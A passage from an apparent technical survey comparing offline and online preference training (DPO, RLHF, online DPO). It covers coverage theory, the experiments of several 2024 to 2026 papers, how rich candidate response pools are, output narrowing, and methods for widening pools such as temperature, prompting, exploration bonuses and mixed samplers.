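DPO trains on a limited set of responses, but the policy can write others. *Coverage* measures how well the data represents the responses that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to derive a formal difference between offline DPO and RLHF. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, and ask how much more likely another policy $\pi$ can make any response:

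$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

*Global coverage* requires one constant $C$ that works for every possible policy. *Partial coverage* requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. In both cases, the guarantee is that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C$ times the typical error in the learned reward. Offline DPO needs global coverage to have any guarantee, whereas RLHF needs only partial coverage.

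The proof uses a case with three possible responses. Suppose the reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, so the best policy never writes it either. Suppose also that DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are both 0.01 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the loss is as low as it can be. But at $\beta = 0.1$, each of these two responses is only $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times as likely as it should be. Probabilities must sum to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged and may be terrible.

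The KL divergence from the reference policy is now infinite. Offline DPO cannot detect this because it never samples from the policy. RLHF samples from it, so its KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R/\beta$.

Real language models give every response some probability, so global coverage always holds for some $C$, but the constant can be enormous. If a response has a log-probability of −48 under the reference policy, a policy that always writes it makes it about $7 \times 10^{20}$ ($e^{48}$) times as likely, and a guarantee multiplied by that number is useless. Partial coverage excludes this policy when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, because its KL divergence is 48 and the limit is 20. But a policy that writes the response only a tenth of the time has a KL divergence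 of about 4.5, which is within the limit, and still makes the response about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times as likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially even under partial coverage, and RLHF's theoretical advantage depends on their assumption that it stays reasonably small.

To test the idea in practice, they built a hybrid method called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to offline pairs, but also samples responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence and penalise it. Nobody labels these samples. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

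| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Offline DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Offline DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

So fresh responses can help even without labels, by keeping the policy from drifting. But HyPO's win rate was below PPO's, and Swamy and colleagues doubt that drift explains the whole gap between offline and online training. They point out that SimPO, a loss with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. In their experiment, the gap remained even though the offline and online runs used the same regularisation.

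In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a looser version of the coverage idea, in which online training does better because a changing policy produces more varied data. They trained T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters, using IPO instead of DPO. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

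In one experiment, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting policy and the batches are the same. When the pairs were in random order, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline data, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that training still works with slightly old responses. On most tasks, then, the policy gained much from the online pairs only if it saw them around the time it was writing similar responses.

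This does not refute Song and colleagues. The saved pairs cover what the online policy wrote, but a policy that trains on them in random order may drift towards other responses. A more serious limitation is that the theorems apply to RLHF with a KL penalty, and online DPO has no separate penalty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) has since studied on-policy DPO itself, in a simplified setting with linear models.

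### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

A policy may learn most from the mistakes it is currently making, which is one reason to train on fresh responses. Suppose a policy invents sources in 20% of its answers and replies in the wrong language in one in a million. Training against invented sources can free up to 20% of the probability for better answers, while training against the wrong language frees almost nothing. Yet pairs about either mistake start with the same weight in the DPO gradient. A dataset of other models' responses can contain many pairs about mistakes that this policy never makes. Pairs built from fresh responses cover the policy's current mistakes, and pairs about a mistake no longer appear once the policy stops making it.

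In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a related prediction, that fresh responses matter more when the reference policy rarely writes the best responses. They designed tasks in which quality depended only on length, so they knew the true reward. In their main experiments, they trained with PPO on batches of 64 to 256 responses, using 64 per update. With batches of 256, the last update on each batch used responses that were three updates old.

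| What earns a high reward | Responses in the preference data | Effect of fresher responses |
|---|---|---|
| Being short, which the reference policy rarely is | Similar to the reference policy's | Shorter responses, reached sooner |
| Being short | Mostly cut short artificially | A larger advantage |
| Being close to the average length | Similar to the reference policy's | Almost none |

Online DPO learned faster and ended with better results than offline DPO or PPO on both tasks that rewarded short responses, but all methods performed about the same when the best length was already typical. In a test on general instructions rather than length, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model that imitated human preferences, training on fresher responses again led to higher rewards. This test used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and reward-weighted regression,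 which imitates good responses more strongly than bad ones.

Their results also suggest how fresh responses help when DPO shifts probability to bad responses. DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, and the freed probability goes to responses outside the dataset. This happened with the small Pythia model, although a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to make the chosen responses more likely. Tang and colleagues saw chosen responses from the dataset become less likely in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones. Offline training can keep raising the probability of a bad response that nobody has judged. In online training, the policy starts to produce that response, the judge rejects it, and the next update makes it less likely.

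None of these experiments varied only whether the policy would have written the rejected response, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Swamy and colleagues also object to a common argument for learning from one's own mistakes. In robotics, a learner that practises can find out how to recover after an error, but a language model normally cannot delete what it has written, so it has less to gain from such practice. The argument about where the probability lies does not depend on recovery, but it does not answer their main objection that the labels on the new responses still come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. Those labels are useful only if the reward model can judge new responses better than the policy can.

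### Ranking unfamiliar responses

A DPO policy's implicit rewards rank any two responses. Offline training directly corrects this ranking only for responses in the dataset, but ranking errors on other responses also affect what the policy generates. In online training, a separate judge ranks the policy's new responses, so training can correct the policy's ranking errors on them.

Separate preference models seem to judge responses more accurately than policies do. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models ranked about 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also better on responses generated during online training, though they became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. They had the advantage of reading both responses together before choosing.

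Swamy and colleagues removed that advantage by training three models to score one response at a time, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same pairs. The first, a conventional reward model, gives the complete response a single score. The second uses the sum of the response's token log-probabilities. The third uses DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. On held-out pairs, the conventional reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. They then used each model to select the best of $N$ new summaries. The order stayed the same as $N$ grew, whether the summaries came from the starting policy or from a policy trained with offline DPO.

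But poor ranking cannot be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues found little correlation between how well an offline policy ranked the dataset's pairs and how well it wrote. Their online policies wrote better than the offline ones but ranked fewer than half of these pairs correctly. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. So online training does not seem to work by making the policy's implicit reward reliable. It can succeed with an unreliable one because another model ranks the responses.

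It is also unclear why the reward model should be better at this, since it starts from the same network as the policy and learns from the same pairs. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, it did better even on held-out pairs from the original source, so unfamiliar responses are not the underlying cause.

### Judging is easier than writing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes less work than filling one in. Swamy and colleagues argue that this difference, called a *generation-verification gap*, explains why a reward model learns more than a policy from the same set of pairs. A reward model only has to score a finished summary. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good all the possible continuations are.

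Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. If the rule for a good summary is simple, the reward model can learn it from the available pairs, and online training then searches for a policy that satisfies it. Offline DPO has to find the policy directly, among many that fit the pairs equally well but do not follow any simple rule. The theorem that online and offline training give equal results holds for perfect learners searching the same set of policies, but in practice the reward model steers online training towards a smaller part of that set.

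To check that judging summaries really is easy, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ summaries about as well as models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. They then tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** A policy that writes only two words has little to plan ahead. Online DPO improved the win rate of the offline policy by about one point at most.
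- **Overlap with a reference summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. To judge this, a model has to know the human summary, and a model that knows it could simply write it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

Further experiments tested two other explanations for the gap. Generating responses for almost three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate, although it should have helped if fresh responses merely made optimisation easier. If reward models did better only because they learn from more varied data, their advantage should disappear when all the labelled pairs come from the starting policy. In that test, online DPO from the starting policy did no better than offline DPO, but another round on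 responses from the policy trained offline still improved the result.

That last experiment also helps separate two possible explanations for the gain in the main comparison. The online pairs were the best and worst of 25 responses, so they differed from the offline pairs in contrast as well as in source. If contrast were responsible for the gain, online DPO from the starting policy should have beaten offline DPO in the last experiment too.

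Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The ROUGE-L result could also occur if the reward model were bad at judging the overlap, and Guo and colleagues had found that online training with a weak judge can do worse than offline training. Two-word summaries may leave too little room for any improvement. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough human pairs, but it did not close on the data available. All the tests used summarisation.

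### Better responses, other losses and larger models

Offline data might also fall short because its responses are not good enough. Tang and colleagues tested this by having highly trained online policies write both responses in every pair, with the 11-billion-parameter preference model supplying the labels. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting policy only slightly. They then tried other combinations:

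| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset's sources, which the starting policy had learned to imitate | Good |
| The starting policy and an online policy after 800 steps | Good |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Poor |
| An online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Poor |

The data worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy or something close to it, which fits the idea that a policy learns most from responses it might write itself. A large difference in quality within each pair was not enough to help.

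When Tang and colleagues changed the loss so that the policy only learned to imitate the better response in each pair, online training still did better than offline training on most tasks. But shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the pairs mattered much less than with a loss that also makes rejected responses less likely. The gap between offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. In 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, a more recent model with 8 billion parameters still gained a great deal from fresh responses.

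### When other responses work better

All these explanations assume that the policy can produce responses worth learning from. If only one in a hundred of its responses is good, about 92% of batches of eight will contain no good response, and the judge can then only choose between bad ones. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a general limit of online preference training, which cannot by itself reach desirable behaviour that the policy rarely shows.

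Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the best source of data depended on the starting policy. Their off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models. Their on-policy responses came from the policy in training, and the same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. They trained each policy for two rounds, with every combination of data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent:

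| First round, then second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy only | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy only | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

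Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did much better when it was trained on other models' responses first and its own afterwards. Phi-2 improved little with any of the data, and its differences are too small to mean much alone, but two other weak starting policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with off-policy data. Pythia-6.9B is more than twice the size of Phi-2, so small size alone doesn't explain why a starting policy is weak.

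Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak policy first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and only later benefits from good responses close to its own. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own, while UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 12.5 points with Zephyr's own responses, 8.6 with Llama-3's, and 3.0 with UltraFeedback's. This may explain why Tang and colleagues had so little success with excellent responses from a single policy, which lacked variety and were far from what the starting policy would write.

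A developer can estimate before training which data to use. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues take two responses from the policy and two from the dataset, and have the judge compare the policy's responses with the dataset's. If the dataset's responses win more often, the developer should train on the dataset, and otherwise on the policy's own responses. For DPO, this rule picked the better option at 14 of the 15 starting points tested. The exception was Zephyr after one round of training on its own responses. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but it still gained more from training on UltraFeedback.

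*CroCo* (2026), a method for improving models in several languages with their own responses, gives some evidence the other way. The 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points when trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas it won in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality. But the smaller model's responses may well have been worse, which could also explain the difference.

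#### Mixing sources

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that simply mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs consistently beats using either alone. In its experiments, on-policy data helped mainly with reasoning tasks that have a correct answer, and off-policy data with more general tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues instead found the larger online advantage in general instructions, but they made a different comparison. Their offline responses came from the starting policy, so they measured the value of freshness. *SIMPLEMIX* compared different sources, and responses from other models can contain things that the policy would not have written.

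A developer can also mix sources within a pair. *Compass-v3* (2025), which describes a language model for online shopping in Southeast Asia, takes all rejected responses from the current policy but chosen responses from both the policy and stronger models. This makes sense if rejected responses should reflect the policy's own mistakes and chosen ones should include things it cannot yet do. The developers also recommend off-policy data for small, structured tasks such as calling a software tool, where good responses vary little and the policy has less to explore. These are design choices rather than results from a controlled comparison. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise that takes less computation: generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training and adding it to an existing dataset.

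#### Offline training for research agents

Long tasks make fresh responses expensive. A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps, and each attempt during online training can add search fees. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoided these fees by training such an agent entirely offline, with DPO as the last stage. The agent matched agents of up to 30 billion parameters trained with online reinforcement learning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it scored 13.8, at least as high as the online-trained agents WebExplorer-8B and ASearcher-Web-QwQ.

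Swamy and colleagues predicted that online training would have a larger advantage on tasks like this, because planning many steps ahead makes writing a response harder relative to judging one. *OffSeeker*'s results do not settle whether this is true, because the agents it was compared with started from different models and learned from different data. Online training might also have improved the same model further. But for a developer with little money for searches, an offline agent that is as good as existing online ones may be enough.

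## What makes a pool of candidate responses rich

A policy can learn little from excellent responses that it would never write, as Tang and colleagues found, and a lot from ordinary ones that it wrote itself. The usefulness of a *candidate pool*, the set of responses available for one prompt, therefore depends on more than their average quality. Researchers often call a useful pool "rich" or "diverse", but they use these words for at least four properties that don't always occur together:

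| Property | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The policy is likely to write responses like these | Average log-probability per token under the policy |
| Quality spread | Some responses are better than others | Standard deviation of reward |
| Variety of content | The responses contain different ideas, not just different wordings | Effective number of distinct ideas |
| Ceiling | The best response is good | Highest reward in the pool |

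### Measuring the four properties

**Match.** The average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to a pool's responses is hard to interpret alone. For the policy's own samples, the negative of this average is an estimate of the policy's entropy, so a high value may only mean that the policy always writes the same thing. Comparing the pool's average with the average for the policy's own responses is more informative. If the policy's own responses average −1.2 per token and another model's average −2.0, the totals over 40 tokens are −48 and −80, so the policy is roughly 80 trillion times less likely to write the other model's response than one of its own.

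**Quality spread.** The standard deviation of the rewards depends on the judge's scale. If rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the judge picks the better of two random responses about 72% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this falls to 53%, and most labels are nearly random. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.33 when one in eight is, and zero when none are.

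**Variety of content.** Measuring variety of content requires first sorting the responses by idea. If idea $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the pool, the effective number of ideas is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. Eight responses with eight different ideas score 8, and eight with the same idea score 1. If six of eight metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the score is about 2.1. An even split between two ideas has nearly the same score, 2.0, although the most common idea has a 50% share instead of 75%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of the most common idea.

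Sorting responses takes effort, so researchers often count distinct words or compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. But responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between responses that expressed different ideas.

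The best response in a larger pool tends to have a higher reward, but the gains diminish as the pool grows. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight responses is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above it. Generating eight times as many responses therefore raises the best reward by less than one standard deviation on average.

### Four difficult pools

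Some pools are rich by one measure and useless by another:

| Pool | Match | Quality spread | Variety of content | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight paraphrases of one answer by the policy | High | Near zero | One idea | As good as that answer |
| Eight wrong solutions by the policy to a maths problem | High | Zero if the checker only marks right or wrong | Up to eight different mistakes | Zero |
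| Incoherent text sampled at a high temperature | Low | Low | Many words but few recognisable ideas | Low |
| Excellent responses by a much stronger model | Low | Usually low | Depends on the model | High |

The paraphrases may still receive different scores, for instance because the reward model scores longer responses higher. The measured spread is then positive, but training on the pair mostly makes the policy's responses longer.

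Variety does not guarantee a training pair. The eight wrong solutions differ, but their spread is zero if the judge gives them all the same score. A judge that gives credit for partial progress could rank them and produce a useful spread.

Adding one coherent response to the incoherent pool gives it a large spread and makes labelling easy, but training on the resulting pair mainly lowers the probability of text that the policy almost never writes at its normal temperature. A large spread therefore helps only among responses that the policy could plausibly write. For the same reason, a pool of excellent responses that the policy didn't write becomes more useful when a developer adds some that it did. Pairs that mixed the two worked well in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

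### What sampling from the policy supplies

Sampling with the policy's current parameters and unaltered probabilities guarantees match, but not the other three properties.

Spread and variety depend heavily on the prompt. A question with one short answer allows little of either, but even open-ended prompts can produce uniform responses. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, so responses to other prompts should vary more.

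Sampling more responses raises the quality of the best one, but it leaves the expected spread about the same and adds new ideas slowly. If an idea has an 80% chance of appearing in each response, all eight responses in a pool will contain it 17% of the time. If the chance is 90%, all eight will contain it 43% of the time.

How rich a pool is also depends on the stage of training. In the semi-online experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall during maths training, and about half the maths prompts gave no usable pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking entropy, the share of word sequences that are unique, and the width of the reward distribution. It treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse.

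The best response in a pool can only be as good as what the policy can already write, so a larger pool doesn't help in practice when good responses are extremely rare. Narrow output lowers this limit further because repeated samples repeat the same approach. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to control the variety of a model's output, describes improvement stalling in reinforcement learning when all the rewards come from variants of one solution.

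### How preference training narrows output

The formula for the best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, predicts some narrowing. Suppose the reference model uses ten ideas equally often, and the judge scores one of them 0.3 higher than the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses that idea 69% of the time, and the effective number of ideas falls from 10 to about 3.7. At $\beta = 0.5$, the idea's share rises only to 17%.

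This would be reasonable if the favoured idea were really better. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. If the judge adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ to the true reward $r$, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

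With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5. If one of two equally good responses was ten times as likely as the other, it becomes about 32 times as likely. More labels would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the same bias more precise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, and notes that annotators favour more likely text even among equally correct responses.

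Researchers were concerned about narrowing before these explanations appeared. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of models trained with RLHF. A 2024 paper by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues on how RLHF affects diversity became a standard reference for the claim that RLHF reduces it.

#### A test with invented people

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, compared models before and after preference training. Many of the team also worked on the semi-online experiments. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a strict data format. DPO training used valid outputs as chosen responses and invalid ones as rejected. The team then sampled 10,000 outputs and divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid outputs, averaging over the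 three attributes:

| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct values per valid output | Approximate number of distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| After offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| After online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 1.2% | 120 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, changes how to interpret the offline result. A model with more valid outputs has more chances to repeat itself, so its ratio tends to fall even if its range of ideas has not changed. After offline DPO, the model produced more distinct values than before. Online DPO did narrow the output, producing fewer distinct values from more than twice as many valid responses.

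The reward in this task depended only on the format, so the best policy would have kept the relative probabilities of all valid people unchanged. Online DPO therefore reduced variety more than its objective required, probably because of a feedback loop. When the policy happens to sample a name often, that name appears more often among the chosen responses, which makes the policy still more likely to sample it. The task used only one prompt, which may have made the effect unusually strong.

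#### The "Artificial Hivemind" debate

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested more than 70 released models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, sampling 50 responses per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and were sometimes identical. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than a developer hopes.

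Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired responses as a baseline, whose similarity was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these responses answer different prompts, so almost any two relevant answers to the same prompt would look alike by comparison. They instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% or 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

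Neither study has a reliable sample of human responses. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might also give that answer very often. The studies also do not compare the same models before and after preference training, so they can show that output is concentrated but not that preference training caused it. Other kinds of fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are more varied than their target data, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too much variety and too little.

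### Does strong pretraining make pools rich?

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that rich pools may explain why their selection rule gained almost nothing over random selection in online DPO. They argue that modern models learn so much from web text that preference training mainly adjusts their style. If so, the policy's own responses are already informative, and random selection provides "cheap diversity". They present this as a hypothesis and do not report the spread or variety of their pools.

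Oh and colleagues describe the pools as "in-distribution", which means they match the policy, but a weak policy's samples match that policy just as well. Strong pretraining should raise the ceiling, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that Llama-3 gained more from its own responses than Zephyr did before any preference training. However, Llama-3 had also been through much more training after pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

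A more capable model can produce less varied responses. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the people it invented had about a ninth as many distinct attributes. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the effective number of ideas per topic averaged only 3.3 across twelve topics, even though the responses came from 15 recent models. A pool of eight responses from one model will usually contain fewer ideas.

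These are finished products with extensive post-training. Oh and colleagues started online DPO from policies fine-tuned for a single pass over the chosen responses, so their pools may well have been more varied. Preference training also does not always need different ideas, since two versions of the same idea can differ in accuracy or tone. But *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) found that both diversity and quality mattered when choosing responses for annotation.

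Strong pretraining is thus a good reason to expect the best responses in a pool to be good, but not to expect the pool to be varied. A tie between a selection rule and random selection also doesn't prove that the pool is rich, because the choice of pairs would matter just as little if the responses were nearly identical.

### Widening the pool

A developer can make the pool more varied by changing how the policy generates responses, or make later pools more varied by changing how the policy is trained. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that create more varied candidates from those that select varied responses afterwards. All of these methods make the responses match the policy less closely, lower their quality, or require more computation.

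#### Temperature

Before choosing each token, the model divides its token scores by the temperature $T$. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Raising the temperature requires no extra computation.

Raising the temperature can add too little variety where it is most needed. On prompts that asked models to choose evenly between options, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that over 94% of calls gave the same answer. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 in log-probability. A lead of 14 makes that option about 1.2 million times as likely as the alternative at $T = 1$, and still about 1,100 times as likely at $T = 2$.

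Errors accumulate in longer responses. If a higher temperature adds a 1% chance of a bad token at each step, 87% of 200-token responses will contain at least one. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature in the invented-person task, quality fell sharply. *Min-p sampling* is meant to prevent this by discarding tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues used it at $T = 2$ and found fewer extreme repetitions, but 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7.

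Any temperature other than 1 also changes the distribution, so the samples no longer match the policy exactly.

#### Different prompts

Rewording the prompt is another easy option. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as asking for something original or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt had the largest effect on the embeddings, raising the number of directions in which they varied within a model from about 17 to 29.

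The effect on ideas was smaller. With the best prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. The share of responses that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The study did not test whether quality suffered.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model to write several responses at once and give a probability for each. A developer then samples from this list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that only requests many different answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%.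 Much of the benefit may come from requesting a list, which lets the model avoid answers it has already given.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also lists other approaches, including adding random strings to the prompt and prompting in several languages. If the altered prompt is used only to generate the pool, the responses may no longer match the policy, because DPO still trains on the original prompt, under which the policy may assign them very low probability. A developer can check this by computing the responses' log-probabilities under the original prompt.

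#### Exploration bonuses

Sampling differently cannot do much about responses that the policy almost never writes. An *exploration bonus* changes the training objective so that the policy moves towards responses about which the judge has provided little information. In general form, the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}}(\pi)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. The principle is optimism: training treats an untested response as potentially good until the judge has assessed something like it. The policy then becomes more likely to write such responses, so they appear in later pools and receive labels. If they are bad, ordinary DPO updates make them unlikely again.

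*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced XPO, which adds a bonus of this kind to online DPO with a one-line change. The bonus is meant to reach responses outside the range the initial model would normally produce, which makes XPO one of the few methods aimed at the ceiling. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, XPO needs a limited number of samples, and reports a small experiment in which it matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses bonuses to reduce its dependence on the original dataset's coverage.

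*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) introduces a later method and illustrates the benefit with a toy problem. Plain DPO settled on a locally best option, while the policy with a bonus kept exploring and found the best one overall. Language models have far more possible responses, most of them worthless, so a bonus can waste labels on bad text. The bonus also needs tuning, and the same paper tried values of $\kappa$ from 1 down to 0.00000001.

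#### The choice of sampler

A developer can also sample the two responses in a pair from different distributions. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies how this affects the speed of learning, measured by how fast the error on a pair shrinks. The error is the difference between the true reward gap and the policy's implicit reward gap.

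In a simplified setting with a finite list of responses and no noise, choosing both responses uniformly at random guarantees an error of at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. The mixed sampler guarantees at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

The difference comes from the logistic function, which flattens out when one response is much better than the other. For such pairs, an error in the reward gap changes the predicted preference only slightly, so the correction is weak. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing these pairs more often. It combines uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a distribution tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from a distribution tilted towards low implicit reward. With the right proportions and learning rate, the main part of the error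 cancels at every step.

For language models, Shi and colleagues replace each uniform pair with two samples from the policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that increases the policy's changes from the reference policy by half, $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, and the other from a distribution halfway between the two policies, $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$. They approximate these distributions by combining the two models' token scores, so both models must run during generation.

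The table gives win rates against the starting model on test prompts after three rounds of training, in per cent:

| Where the two responses come from | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the current policy at all, which adds 5.0 and 4.5 points. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the 0.9-point gain is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and calculated the win rates, so the win rates do not show whether people or another judge would see an improvement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on public benchmarks.

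#### Diverse Preference Optimization

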